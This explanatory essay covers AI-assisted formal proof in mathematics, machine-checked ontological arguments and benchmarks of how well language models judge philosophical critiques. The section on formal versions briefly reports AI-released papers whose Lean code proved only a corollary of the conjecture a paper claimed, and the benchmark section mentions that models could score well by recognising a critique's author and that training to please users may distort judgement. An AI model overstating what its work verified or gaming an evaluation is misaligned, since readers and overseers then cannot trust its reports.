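People can protect themselves by writing the formal statement before they see any proof, then using software to confirm that the proof is of that statement. This works well for Fermat's Last Theorem, which fits on one line, but many statements depend on long chains of definitions. To understand what Axiom proved about simple groups, a reader would have to check about 5,600 lines of definitions, and in November Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate ones. He thinks the best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's agents proved the theorem. If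 a definition had described the wrong group, the theorem's list of groups would probably have been incomplete and the theorem false. But the proof might not have exposed a definition that was loose enough to cover extra groups.

Sometimes no one even claims that the formal and informal versions match. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. By Buzzard's count, the code for about 38 of the 290 formalised results didn't include the paper's main theorem. One paper claimed to prove a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proved only a corollary of that conjecture. OpenAI had not said otherwise, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily have been misled.

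An informal question may also have no single correct formal translation. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of problems posed by Erdős, found that some were ambiguous and had to work out the most sensible version of each (Quanta Magazine, 2026). This is conceptual work within mathematics, and philosophers would have to do much more of it to formalise their own questions.

### Proof and understanding

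The geometer William Thurston argued in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that mathematicians exist to advance human understanding of mathematics, not just to produce theorems. Early in his career he proved a series of striking results about foliations, a way of dividing a space into layers. Within a few years most mathematicians had left the subject, and some were advising students to avoid it because Thurston was "cleaning it out". He came to think his papers had been too hard to read and that his colleagues had wanted a way of thinking more than answers. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put more effort into explaining the background so that others could join in.

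In *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it*, the number theorist Frank Calegari (2026) describes a similar decline after mathematicians announced the classification of finite simple groups in 1983. Many turned to other subjects, although good questions remained, such as why the Monster, the largest of the exceptional groups, exists. Answering a famous question can therefore slow a field if people conclude that nothing is left to do.

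*After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) distinguishes logical proofs, which a machine can check without understanding them, from intelligible proofs, which give people ideas they can use. In the past nobody could write an enormous logical proof without first understanding why the theorem was true, so mathematicians usually got both. AI can now produce a logical proof without an intelligible one. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, have solutions that break down in finite time. A Lean proof left little doubt about the answer, but Avigad and colleagues found the accompanying paper mostly incomprehensible.

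De Toffoli and Duede add that the opposite failure is at least as serious. Their example is Thurston's own major theorem about three-dimensional spaces, for which he had not published complete proofs. Two critics had called the theorem a roadblock because others could neither rely on it nor get credit for finishing the proof.

The Jacobian counterexample shows what it takes to turn an answer into understanding. Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), calls the check extremely quick but says that the formula looks at first like a "massive miracle". For the determinant to be constant, more than a thousand coefficients have to cancel out. Tao then rebuilds the example from simpler parts, starting with the multiplication of a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. A typical cubic is a product of three linear factors, $L_1L_2L_3$, and there are three ways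 to split it into a linear and a quadratic part:

$$L_1 \cdot (L_2L_3), \qquad L_2 \cdot (L_1L_3), \qquad L_3 \cdot (L_1L_2).$$

All three give the same cubic, so three different inputs of $F$ can give the same output. Another part of the construction still lacks a geometric explanation that satisfies Tao.

Proof assistants can also help people understand proofs. In December 2020 Peter Scholze, a German mathematician, asked for help in checking a difficult theorem that he had proved with Dustin Clausen. He still had small doubts about it and suspected that nobody else had gone through the details. A team led by Johan Commelin finished the check, known as the Liquid Tensor Experiment, in 2022. According to a presentation from Lean (2026), the team verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it. Scholze, however, said that the work had helped him see what made the argument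 succeed. But people discussed the formal proof with him as they wrote it, and nobody gets that experience from a finished file of 13 million lines.

Some mathematicians think that pursuing answers alone is harmful. In September 2026, Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major problems but argue that companies damage the field by treating those problems as benchmarks. Henry Cohn argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026) that understanding also matters for a practical reason, because people who lack it can't work out what they need to ask.

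Many users of mathematics need only the answer. Hardly anyone has read the whole proof of the classification of finite simple groups, but mathematicians regularly rely on the list of groups it established. Anthropic thinks formal proofs should not replace readable ones, but may be the only feasible way to keep up with what AI produces.

### Does AI supply new concepts?

Humans posed all of the problems described here, and Fermat's dates from around 1637. Many of the definitions the agents wrote for Fermat's Last Theorem also came from existing mathematics. Models earn reward in Lean for proving a statement, but not for choosing a fruitful definition or asking a good question.

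Claude's Fermat proof suggests that formal proofs can become repetitive when acceptance by Lean is the main goal. About two in five of the theorem statements in its proof files also appear word for word in another file, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. A mathematician would normally look for a general version and prove it once. Avigad and colleagues, several of whom have long experience of formalisation, say that part of the pleasure of formalising by hand is finding better concepts. They consider Claude's code impressive but of little lasting value.

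Some of the repetition arose because the project had agents prove each theorem in isolation. Axiom took more care over reuse in *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, which it released in November. This single library of about 16 million lines covers a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry. AI can apparently help organise a large body of concepts, although people had already spent two decades organising these.

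There are also signs of originality. Calegari thinks OpenAI's October papers contain "tremendous ideas" despite being "atrociously written", and Axiom's project led to a new result in group theory. Avigad and colleagues praise OpenAI's work on the unit distance problem because it contributed to understanding and other mathematicians built on it. Those effects are a better test of a new idea than the fame of the problem it solves, but they may take years to judge. Calegari notes that the October papers did almost nothing to advance the broadest problems of the Langlands program, a set of conjectures connecting number theory with other parts of mathematics. He hopes AI will free mathematicians to look beyond the first conjecture they can't prove and ask larger questions.

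### What philosophy has in common with mathematics

Philosophy shares several of the conditions that made progress in mathematics fast. Neither field needs laboratories, and both have well-known open questions and centuries of writing for models to learn from. Philosophers can also use logic to check whether a conclusion follows from its premises.

However, mathematicians mostly agree on their axioms and definitions, while philosophers don't. Even if a machine confirmed that an argument against free will was valid, defenders of free will could still reject a premise, as they do now. This disagreement also makes it harder to divide philosophical work among many agents. Once Lean has accepted a theorem, an agent can build on it without reading the proof, but a philosopher who builds on someone else's conclusion has to take on all its disputed premises.

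Mathematics that nobody has formalised may be a better comparison for philosophy. More than half of OpenAI's 722 papers had no Lean code, and nine people checked the unit distance proof. Models can therefore produce long, correct arguments in ordinary language, and some of that ability may carry over to philosophy. But mathematicians can usually agree on whether such an argument works. Within about five weeks of the October release, three of the papers without Lean code were withdrawn because of a sign error. If the papers had been about ethics, philosophers would probably still disagree about which ones to withdraw.

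## Can philosophical arguments be formalised and checked by machine?

In the seventeenth century, Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz hoped that people would settle philosophical disputes by writing their claims in a universal symbolic language and calculating who was right. *Notes on Gödel's and Scott's variants of the ontological argument* (Benzmüller and Scott, 2025) quotes his prediction that such a language would let people reason about metaphysics and morals much as they do about geometry.

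Once an argument is written in a formal language, software can now check whether the conclusion follows from the premises, report which premises the proof used and sometimes detect contradictions among them. Some of the best-known attempts at this involve ontological arguments, which try to prove by reasoning alone that God exists.

### Anselm's argument

In the eleventh century Anselm of Canterbury described God as something than which nothing greater can be conceived. In 1991 Paul Oppenheimer and Edward Zalta reconstructed his argument from three premises, which are roughly:

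- There is a conceivable thing than which nothing greater is conceivable.
- Of any two different things, one is greater than the other.
- If the thing than which nothing greater is conceivable did not exist in reality, something greater than it would be conceivable.

"Thing" here includes mere objects of thought. One of any two things is always greater, so there can be only one greatest conceivable thing. If it didn't exist in reality, we could conceive of something greater, which contradicts its description. So it exists in reality.

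Oppenheimer and Zalta later gave the argument to Prover9, a program that searches for proofs by assuming that the conclusion is false and looking for a contradiction. As they reported in *A Computationally-Discovered Simplification of the Ontological Argument* (2011), this led them to a version with a single premise, the one about non-existence. If $g$ is the greatest conceivable thing, $E(g)$ means that $g$ exists in reality and $C(y)$ means that $y$ is conceivable, the premise is

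$$\neg E(g) \rightarrow \exists y\,\big(C(y) \text{ and } y \text{ is greater than } g\big).$$

Let $g$ stand for "the greatest conceivable thing", and suppose $g$ does not exist in reality. Then something conceivable is greater than $g$. In the logic that Oppenheimer and Zalta use, this can be true only if there is such a thing as $g$, at least in thought. But if there is, then by definition nothing conceivable is greater than it. This is a contradiction, so $g$ exists in reality.

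Reducing the argument to one premise makes it easier to see why a doubter would reject that premise. The premise implies that $g$ exists. Conversely, if $g$ exists, the premise is true, because standard logic counts an "if" statement with a false condition as true. The premise and the conclusion are therefore equivalent. Vestrucci (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and in God's Existence*, reports that Oppenheimer and Zalta also thought the argument valid but unable to show that God exists without independent support for the premise.

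The translation for Prover9 also contained mistakes. Pawel Garbacz noticed some of them in a 2012 reply, and Oppenheimer and Zalta (2017) explain them in *A Computational Implementation of the Ontological Argument (Corrected)*. One of them was giving God a name at the start. In Prover9, every name must refer to something, but Anselm first has to show that there is something to name. Once they had repaired the translation, Prover9 needed all three premises. The one-premise argument is still valid, but it is not the proof that Prover9 found.

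In 2021 they restated the premise to cover anything than which nothing greater is conceivable, without assuming that there is such a thing. An atheist can accept this version, because it is true if there is no such thing. The argument then depends on the other premises again, and an atheist can ask why anyone should believe there is a greatest conceivable thing.

### An inconsistency in Gödel's argument

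The logician Kurt Gödel worked on his own ontological argument for decades and showed notes on it to Dana Scott, a fellow logician, in 1970. Its basic notion is a positive property, which is roughly one that a perfect being would have. A God-like being has all of them. Gödel's assumptions include the following:

- Of any property and its negation, exactly one is positive.
- Whatever a positive property necessarily implies is also positive.
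- Necessary existence is positive.

Gödel defined an essence of a thing as a property that necessarily implies all of that thing's properties. A being has necessary existence if, for each of its essences, there must be something that has that essence.

Gödel's 1970 manuscript omitted the requirement that a thing have its own essence, which made his assumptions inconsistent. Nothing could be different from itself, so self-difference implies every property, since there can be no exceptions. Gödel's definition of essence therefore makes self-difference an essence of everything. A being with necessary existence would then require something to be different from itself, so nothing could have necessary existence. An impossible property implies every property, including both self-difference and its negation. Since necessary existence is supposed to be positive, both of these would be positive too,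 which Gödel's assumptions rule out.

In 2013, the automated prover Leo-II found an inconsistency in Gödel's ontological argument. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo, in *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument*, report that nobody had noticed it since the early 1970s and that they needed a long time to understand Leo-II's proof. Another prover found the contradiction in eight seconds on a laptop in a test reported in Benzmüller's *Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4* (2026).

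The discovery had a limited effect. Scott had already added the missing requirement to his own version because it seemed natural, and some of Gödel's earlier notes contain it too. A program that looks for examples satisfying a set of axioms found one for the repaired axioms, with a single possible world and a single God-like being, so they are consistent. In a mailing-list thread headed *Odifreddi*, the mathematician Timothy Chow called the original flaw a "minor, fixable bug". Benzmüller (2022) replied that, as far as he knew, nobody had been aware of it before Leo-II found it.

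Scott's version has a more serious problem, which the philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel had pointed out and the provers confirmed. It implies that everything true is necessarily true:

$$\varphi \rightarrow \Box\varphi,$$

where $\Box$ means "necessarily". Suppose that it is raining. A God-like being then has the property of being such that it is raining. Gödel's argument makes God-likeness an essence of any God-like being, so God-likeness necessarily implies this property. The argument also concludes that a God-like being must exist. It therefore has to be raining in every possible world.

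*Computer Science and Metaphysics* (Kirchner, Benzmüller and Zalta, 2019) notes that one might infer from this that nobody has free will. Some philosophers have weakened the assumptions to avoid the result. C. Anthony Anderson's version avoids it but allows more than one God-like being. Benzmüller and Scott suggest that Gödel may have welcomed the result. The software can show what each version implies, but people still have to decide which implications they can accept.

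### A paradox in a theory of abstract objects

Zalta has also developed a general theory of abstract objects, which distinguishes two ways of having a property. Sherlock Holmes "encodes" being a detective, because the stories describe him as one, but he doesn't "exemplify" it, because he never was one. For any set of properties one can specify, the theory provides an abstract object that encodes exactly those properties.

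This power can lead to a contradiction. Let $K$ be the property of encoding some property that one does not exemplify, and let $a$ be the object that encodes only $K$. If $a$ exemplifies $K$, it must encode a property that it doesn't exemplify. The only property it encodes is $K$, so it doesn't exemplify $K$. But if $a$ doesn't exemplify $K$, then it encodes a property that it doesn't exemplify, and so it does exemplify $K$.

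Philosophers already knew this paradox, and Zalta had blocked it with a rule that definitions of properties could not mention encoding. Daniel Kirchner then translated the theory for the proof assistant Isabelle. Kirchner, Benzmüller and Zalta (2017) explain in *Mechanizing Principia Logico-Metaphysica in Functional Type Theory* that this work revealed the paradox could return, because phrases of the form "the object that ..." could bring encoding back into a definition without breaking the rule. Zalta's later version permits such definitions but lets some of them, including the one for $K$, refer to nothing.

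This result mattered more to current philosophy than the Gödel result, because it led a philosopher to change a theory he was still developing. The work required people as well as software. Kirchner had to spell out rules that readers of the theory could take for granted, and the team used Isabelle to test possible repairs.

### What language models add

Language models can now write much of the formal code. Odifreddi and Gomes (2026) argued that the unwelcome consequence of Gödel's argument, that every truth is necessary, is built into any theory that gives positive properties a certain structure centred on God. Benzmüller (2026), in *Demodalising Gödel's God?*, replied with a computer-checked counterexample that Claude helped prepare. It has two possible worlds and one God-like being, and the positive properties in each world are exactly those the being has there. If it rains in only one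 of the worlds, being such that it rains is positive in that world but not in the other. Both worlds have the required structure, yet the rain is not necessary.

The counterexample shows that the result comes from the further assumption that positive properties are positive in every possible world. Odifreddi and Gomes could still count this assumption as part of the structure. Benzmüller concedes that if they meant only that the structure explains the result, no counterexample could refute them.

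For the Lean project, Benzmüller used Claude to write proofs for 30 files of work on Gödel's argument. Lean checked every proof, and a separate program compared 548 statements with the Isabelle originals and found no differences in their logical form. A companion article, *Proofs Without Nominals* (2026), settled ten statements the earlier work left open.

A program can make such a comparison because both versions are formal, so it can't check either against what Gödel had in mind. Gödel assumed that a combination of positive properties is itself positive, and added in a footnote that this holds for any number of them. The formal version also covers combinations of one property or none, and Benzmüller found that the proof that a God-like being is possible relied on these trivial cases. He thinks including them arguably goes beyond what Gödel intended.

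The problem also arises outside metaphysics. *Formalizing Formal Semantics* (2026) describes a large collection of computer-checked work on how word meanings combine into sentence meanings. Its developers used GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable, and say one person could hardly have built it unaided, although they didn't measure the time saved. They too warn about wrong translations, and add that failing to find a proof doesn't show a claim is false.

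Even a perfect translation of an argument into formal logic may not persuade readers. In *Exploring Simplified Variants of Gödel's Ontological Argument in Isabelle/HOL* (2026), Benzmüller presents a version that needs a weaker logic and does not imply that every truth is necessary. He leaves it to philosophers and theologians to judge whether this version is more persuasive.

### What an impossibility theorem settles

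Some of the clearest formal results in philosophy show that a set of attractive principles cannot all be true. The best-known example comes from the economist Kenneth Arrow, who in 1951 studied rules for combining voters' rankings into a group ranking. Suppose three voters rank three options as follows:

| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | A | B | C |
| Bob | B | C | A |
| Cat | C | A | B |

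Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Majority voting therefore goes round in a circle and produces no ranking. Arrow proved that the trouble is general. With at least three options and two or more voters, no rule meets all of these conditions:

- It produces a consistent ranking whatever the voters' rankings are.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
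- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how voters rank those two.
- No single voter always gets their way.

The proof of Arrow's theorem is settled, but people still disagree about which of its assumptions to give up. A system that awards points for each place on a ballot violates the condition that the group's ranking of two options depend only on how voters rank those two. Some theorists would instead drop Arrow's restriction to rankings and ask voters how strongly they prefer each option.

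Computers can both check such theorems and find new ones. In 2009 Pingzhong Tang and Fangzhen Lin showed that Arrow's theorem follows in general if it holds for two voters and three options. Each voter then has six possible rankings, which makes 36 combinations. A rule assigns one of six group rankings to each combination, so there are

$$6^{36} \approx 10^{28}$$

possible rules, and a program established that none of them works. Two years later Christian Geist and Ulle Endriss gave a computer 20 principles for extending preferences from single objects to sets of objects. It found 84 impossibility theorems, some of them new. People had written the principles, but the search for conflicts was automatic.

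Population ethics, which asks how to compare outcomes with different numbers of people, has similar results. The following version of a puzzle by the philosopher Derek Parfit compares three populations. A life with welfare above zero is worth living.

| Population | Number of people | Welfare of each person |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 billion | 100 |
| Mixed | the same 1 billion, plus 1,000 billion others | 101 for the original billion, 1 for the others |
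| Huge | 1,001 billion | 2 |

The mixed population seems better than the small one, because the original people are better off and everyone else has a life worth living. The huge population seems better than the mixed one, because it has more total welfare (2,002 billion units against 1,101 billion), a higher average and perfect equality. So the huge population should be better than the small one. But many people find it repugnant to prefer lives barely worth living to a billion excellent ones.

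Denying that adding extra people is harmless does not avoid the problem, because the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved a series of impossibility theorems from weaker principles. One of these principles says only that a perfectly equal population is better than another of the same size if everyone in the first is better off than everyone in the second. Every theory of population ethics has to reject at least one of Arrhenius's principles or one of his assumptions about how populations compare.

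Logic does not determine which principle to give up, though the theorems may affect what people are willing to reject. In 2021, 29 philosophers and social scientists published a joint statement that a theory of population ethics need not avoid the repugnant conclusion to be adequate, though they did not agree on which theory is right. The theorems are among Bryan Frances's conditional claims, which experts can accept without sharing a theory. They also show AI developers that no amount of training could make a system satisfy all the principles at once.

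### How Turing defined computation

Formal work can also replace a vague idea with a precise one. In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a procedure that could decide whether any given statement in a basic system of logic is valid. Proving that no such procedure exists requires a precise definition of "procedure", whereas someone who found one could just present it.

In 1936 Alan Turing analysed how a person calculates with pencil and paper. The person writes symbols from a finite list, looks at only a few of them at a time and has only finitely many relevant states of mind. The next step depends only on the current state and the symbols in view. These limits are hard to deny, and they describe a simple machine. Turing then proved that no such machine can solve Hilbert and Ackermann's problem.

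This also rules out the strongest form of Leibniz's hope. A program can eventually find a proof of any valid argument in this logic, but if the argument is invalid, the program may search forever. No general method can determine in advance whether the search will end.

Alonzo Church had proposed a different definition of computation, based on rules for rewriting expressions, and Gödel had formulated another, based on equations. Mathematicians proved that these two definitions and Turing's cover exactly the same functions. Turing's analysis convinced Gödel, though Church's proposal had not. Nobody can prove that the formal definition matches the informal idea, because a proof would need both to be formal. Still, nearly everyone accepts that they match, and nobody has found a function that a person could calculate by following rules but a Turing machine could not.

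### Could "agency", "harm" or "honesty" follow?

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the word "explication" for replacing a vague concept with an exact one. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), he wrote that the new concept should be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful, and as simple as the other three criteria allow. The similarity need not be perfect. When biologists stopped counting whales as fish, they departed from ordinary usage to get a concept that supported more general claims.

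Turing's definition does well on all four, but it was an unusually favourable case. People already agreed about which calculations followed a rule, and applying the definition required no moral judgements. Concepts that matter to alignment seldom have both advantages.

Agency may be the most promising concept to formalise. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. Suppose someone rewires a heater so that the "on" signal cools the room. An ordinary thermostat would keep sending the same signals, so it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the wiring, so the thermostat and its design process together might count as an agent. The definition is exact once we decide where the system begins and ends, and it could be useful for some purposes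 even if it doesn't capture everything people mean by agency.

Harm is harder to formalise because it depends on what people are entitled to expect. The natural definition, that an act harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been, misses some cases. If one poisoner kills a man whom another would have killed a minute later, the victim is hardly worse off, but the first poisoner has surely harmed him. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, instead compare the outcome that an act caused with a default level of well-being. Somebody has to choose that default, because logic can't determine which one is right. For example, a diner who leaves no tip harms the waiter if the default includes a tip, but not otherwise.

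One part of honesty, not asserting what one believes to be false, is easy to define. But true statements can mislead, so we might also require speakers to avoid statements they expect to make the listener's beliefs less accurate. This would rule out many misleading truths, but it wouldn't settle whether to tell a patient the chance of surviving an operation or the chance of dying, since both are accurate.

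AI could propose many more definitions of a concept, test them on thousands of cases and prove which are equivalent. If definitions with very different starting points turned out to agree, as definitions of computability did in the 1930s, that would be some evidence that they had captured the concept. But Church and Turing reached their definitions independently, whereas language models learn from much the same text, so their definitions might agree only because the models share assumptions.

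## How well do current models judge philosophical arguments?

Philosophers mostly argue in ordinary language, where no program can check whether an argument works. A language model that could reliably tell good arguments from bad ones would still help, because it could read far more arguments than any person can. Cooper and colleagues' dataset of expert ratings provides the most direct measurement of this ability.

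### What the experts rated

The 2025 version contains 951 critiques of 442 short texts, each defending a position on a subject such as ethics, decision theory, the philosophy of mind, politics or AI safety. Many of the positions come from books, blogs and magazines. Language models wrote about half of the critiques, and the team picked some of these because its best AI judges disagreed about them.

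Six people supplied 1,458 ratings, and one of them, Emery Cooper, supplied 946. Even a short critique took about 5 to 15 minutes. The raters gave each critique an overall score from 0 to 1 and also scored it on six dimensions:

- Centrality: how much the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false.
- Strength: how far the critique refutes those claims.
- Correctness: how much of what the critique says is true.
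- Clarity: whether a careful reader can work out what it means.
- Dead weight: how much of it contributes nothing to the argument.
- Single issue: whether it keeps to one point.

Centrality times strength estimates how much confidence a reader who had accepted the position should lose. Suppose someone argues that X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true, and that either would establish Z. Z then has a 75% chance. If a critique refutes X completely, the chance of Z falls to 50%, so the centrality of X is

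$$\frac{0.75 - 0.50}{0.75} = \frac{1}{3}.$$

A critique that only halved the chance of X would have a strength of 0.5, and the position would lose a sixth of its support. An appeal to authority, such as "Most philosophers reject this", scores 0 for strength unless the critique also gives their reasons.

### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

One position in the dataset attacks the view that nobody can derive a moral conclusion (an "ought") from purely factual premises (an "is"). It runs roughly as follows:

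1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and both premises seem to be facts about Aunt Dahlia's beliefs.

One critique is that premise 1 already contains an "ought". This objection fails because premise 1 only reports a moral belief. Someone who thinks Bertie should stay single can accept premise 1, just as anyone can accept that some people believe the Earth is flat. Three raters gave the critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05.

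Another critique attacks premise 2. The argument works only if "everything" includes Aunt Dahlia's moral beliefs, so premise 2 has to mean, among other things, that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do, which is a moral claim. The same raters gave this critique 0.95, 1 and 1. A defender could reply that premise 2 never mentions morality and would have no moral content if Aunt Dahlia only had beliefs about the weather. Even if that reply is right, it does not make the critique of premise 1 any stronger.

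Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's 2025 model, gave the critique of premise 1 a score of 0.9. In its reasoning, the model wrote that the premise describes what someone believes, which was the observation it needed to judge the critique correctly. But it then wrote that the premise "smuggles in normative content" and likened this to a well-known fallacy. It may have recognised a familiar objection to similar arguments without checking whether it applied here. Cooper and colleagues count this among the model's largest errors and consider it fairly typical, in that the model reached the wrong verdict without much thought. Showing models a few rated examples first made them reason more thoroughly and prevented some of these failures.

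### How the models scored

A judge's accuracy is hard to measure because a judge that understands nothing can keep its errors small by giving every critique a middling score. By average squared error, a common measure, only a few leading models did better than they would have by giving every critique the dataset's average score of just over 0.3.

The team's main measure therefore looks only at how a model ranks critiques of the same position. If a human rater gave two critiques scores of $r_i$ and $r_j$, with $r_i$ the higher, the model's error on that pair is

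$$\begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the model prefers } i, \\ (r_i - r_j)/2 & \text{if it scores them equally,} \\ r_i - r_j & \text{if it prefers } j. \end{cases}$$

Emery Cooper gave the two Aunt Dahlia critiques 0 and 1, so ranking them in the wrong order counts as an error of 1. Reversing two critiques that she scored 0.45 and 0.43 counts as an error of only 0.02. The final figure averages these errors within each position and then across 255 positions, with 856 pairs in all.

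| Judge | Average error |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 |
| o3-pro | 0.083 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.099 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.115 |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.158 |
| Random guessing | 0.173 |

A judge that got every pair wrong would lose all the points at stake and score about 0.346. Random guessing loses half of the points on average, and GPT-5 lost about 23%. The newest models in the table date from August 2025.

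To compare models with people, the team used a second measure that takes in the other dimensions. Half of it is the difference in overall scores. The rest is a weighted sum of differences in centrality times strength (0.2), clarity (0.1), correctness (0.1), dead weight (0.05) and single issue (0.05). Claude Opus 4's rating of the critique of premise 1 differed from Emery Cooper's by 0.9 overall, by 0.9 on centrality times strength and by 1 on correctness, which gives an error of

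$$0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.73.$$

Typical errors were much smaller. On the 209 critiques that Caspar Oesterheld and Emery Cooper both rated, Oesterheld's ratings differed from Cooper's first ratings by 0.139 on average, and GPT-5's differed by 0.208. The two other raters who shared enough critiques with Cooper to compare were also closer to her ratings than GPT-5 was. So in 2025 the best model was approaching the experts' level but had not reached it.

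### How far the experts agreed

The raters also tested their own agreement on 52 critiques. Four rated all of them and two others rated some, without seeing one another's scores. They then spent seven or eight hours discussing their differences, with instructions to change a rating only for a reason, not just because others disagreed. Their ratings differed from the final average by 0.081 to 0.127 before the discussion and by 0.058 to 0.069 afterwards. GPT-5's ratings differed from that average by 0.169.

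Most of the large disagreements between raters came from reading a text differently or expecting different amounts of detail. Raters who disagreed about whether a critique's conclusion was true could still largely agree on how strong the critique was, which supports the team's assumption that people can judge arguments more easily than conclusions.

Three large disagreements remained after discussion. One concerned the claim that poverty does not reduce people's freedom, because only active interference by others can do that. The critique was that this would oddly make someone born without legs free to walk, but not someone whose government removed their legs at birth. The raters' overall scores for this critique ranged from 0.35 to 0.78, depending largely on how compelling they found the example. Another disagreement concerned a proposal to relocate households so that every district matched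 the country's ethnic mix. The critique was that people have a right to choose where they live. Its scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70, partly because the raters disagreed about whether anyone making such a proposal would already have considered that right.

A model could score fairly well on this dataset by recognising who wrote a critique, without following the argument. The critiques that models wrote are disproportionately weak, while the long ones that the researchers wrote are nearly always strong. The raters were not shown who wrote each critique, but they could often guess.

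### Does training on mathematics and code help?

GPT-5 and o3-pro, the two models at the top of the table, are reasoning models, trained to think at length before answering. Because they also differ from the other models in many other ways, Cooper and colleagues compared ten pairs of identical or closely related models, with and without extended reasoning. Scores improved in six pairs, worsened in three and stayed the same in one. For example, Claude Opus 4.1 improved from 0.090 to 0.086, but Claude Sonnet 4 worsened from 0.098 to 0.112. The average gain was about 0.001, and each score had a margin of error of about 0.02.

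The team's best guess is that developers train extended reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, and that the skill doesn't carry over to conceptual questions.

The paired comparisons support this less than they appear to. Every model had instructions to think step by step, so even the models without extended reasoning wrote out some of their working. Six of the pairs also compare a single model with extended reasoning on and off. If training on mathematics had made that model a better judge in general, it would have helped in both settings, so the difference between them would not measure that benefit. The other four pairs are more informative because each compares an ordinary model with a related one that its developer trained to reason. Three of those reasoning models did better and one did worse, but only one of the differences was larger than 0.01.

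*ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) provides some further support. It combines 33 older datasets into 46 tasks, such as finding an argument's premises or deciding which of two arguments is better. Telling one small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-7b, to think step by step raised its average score from 0.329 to 0.422 on tasks about an argument's perspective, but only from 0.383 to 0.389 on tasks about argument quality, where four worked examples helped slightly more. Some of these datasets contain arguments of only a sentence or two, rated by crowd workers, so they may reveal little about how models handle philosophy.

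Models may also judge philosophy poorly for reasons unrelated to mathematics. They learn from text that contains a lot of bad philosophy along with the good. Cooper and colleagues had worried that training models to please users would distort the models' judgement, and that safety training might discourage them from questioning widely accepted ideas. Newer and larger models generally scored higher, so any such effects did not cancel the gains from building better models.

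A cleaner test would be to train a copy of a model only on mathematics and code, then compare how the copy and the original rate the same critiques.

### Results from 2026

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, tested newer models on a larger version of the dataset, which they now call LMCA. It has 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, a model's LMCA score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts'. The index combines LMCA with two other tests:

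$$\text{index} = 0.6 \times \text{LMCA} + 0.2 \times \text{ACCoRD} + 0.2 \times \text{DTBench}.$$

ACCoRD checks whether a model's answers are consistent. For example, a model that gives a 60% chance that fish are conscious should not give a 70% chance that fish and insects both are. The check finds only errors that make answers inconsistent, so a model can pass and still be wrong. DTBench has 407 multiple-choice questions about decision theory, all with definite answers.

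As of 10 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6 out of 100. Because the experts' own ratings are noisy, the team estimates that a perfect judge would score only about 85 on LMCA, so the highest realistic score on the index is

$$0.6 \times 85 + 0.2 \times 100 + 0.2 \times 100 = 91.$$

The best scores have risen roughly linearly since late 2024, with no sign of slowing. If that continues, the team loosely expects models to start reaching the limit of LMCA around August 2027. Models would then judge these arguments about as well as this group of experts can measure. It would still be unclear whether the experts could recognise an argument better than any they could produce.

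This rise began at about the time companies started releasing reasoning models. Epoch AI found that scores on its own index of general capability have since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without extended reasoning. The two indices use different units, so comparing them can't show whether conceptual reasoning is improving faster than other skills. The timing also doesn't show that training on mathematics caused the conceptual gains, because developers were improving models in other ways too.

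Models with greater general ability aren't always better at conceptual reasoning. Claude Fable 5 was Anthropic's best model on many other benchmarks at the time, but Claude Opus 5 scored higher on this index. At two other companies, the best model overall also scored lower on the index than weaker ones.

A test from law suggests that models are better at recognising a philosophical outlook than at applying it. Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, asked three people with legal training to classify 220 US Supreme Court opinions on fourteen questions. One was whether the opinion leans towards natural law, which ties what the law is to morality, or legal positivism, which separates the two. Any two of these people gave the same answer 69% of the time on average, and leading models agreed with them almost as often. But when ten models predicted a judge's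 decision from a profile of the judge's legal philosophy, they were right only 62% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The best model reached 71%. Neither task tested whether models can tell if a judge has reasoned well.

### Decision theory

Models do best on philosophical questions that have definite answers. Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the DTBench questions correctly, while Epoch AI notes that random guessing would score 40%. A typical question might describe a situation and ask which choice a given decision theory recommends. People can work out the answer even if they reject the theory.

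The test has another 130 questions that ask for a model's own attitudes and have no correct answers. One is Newcomb's problem, in which a player can take a closed box, or both that box and an open one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the player to take only that one, and left it empty otherwise. Taking both boxes always adds $1,000 to whatever the closed box holds, but people who take only the closed box usually get $1 million. Philosophers were split on it in the 2020 survey.

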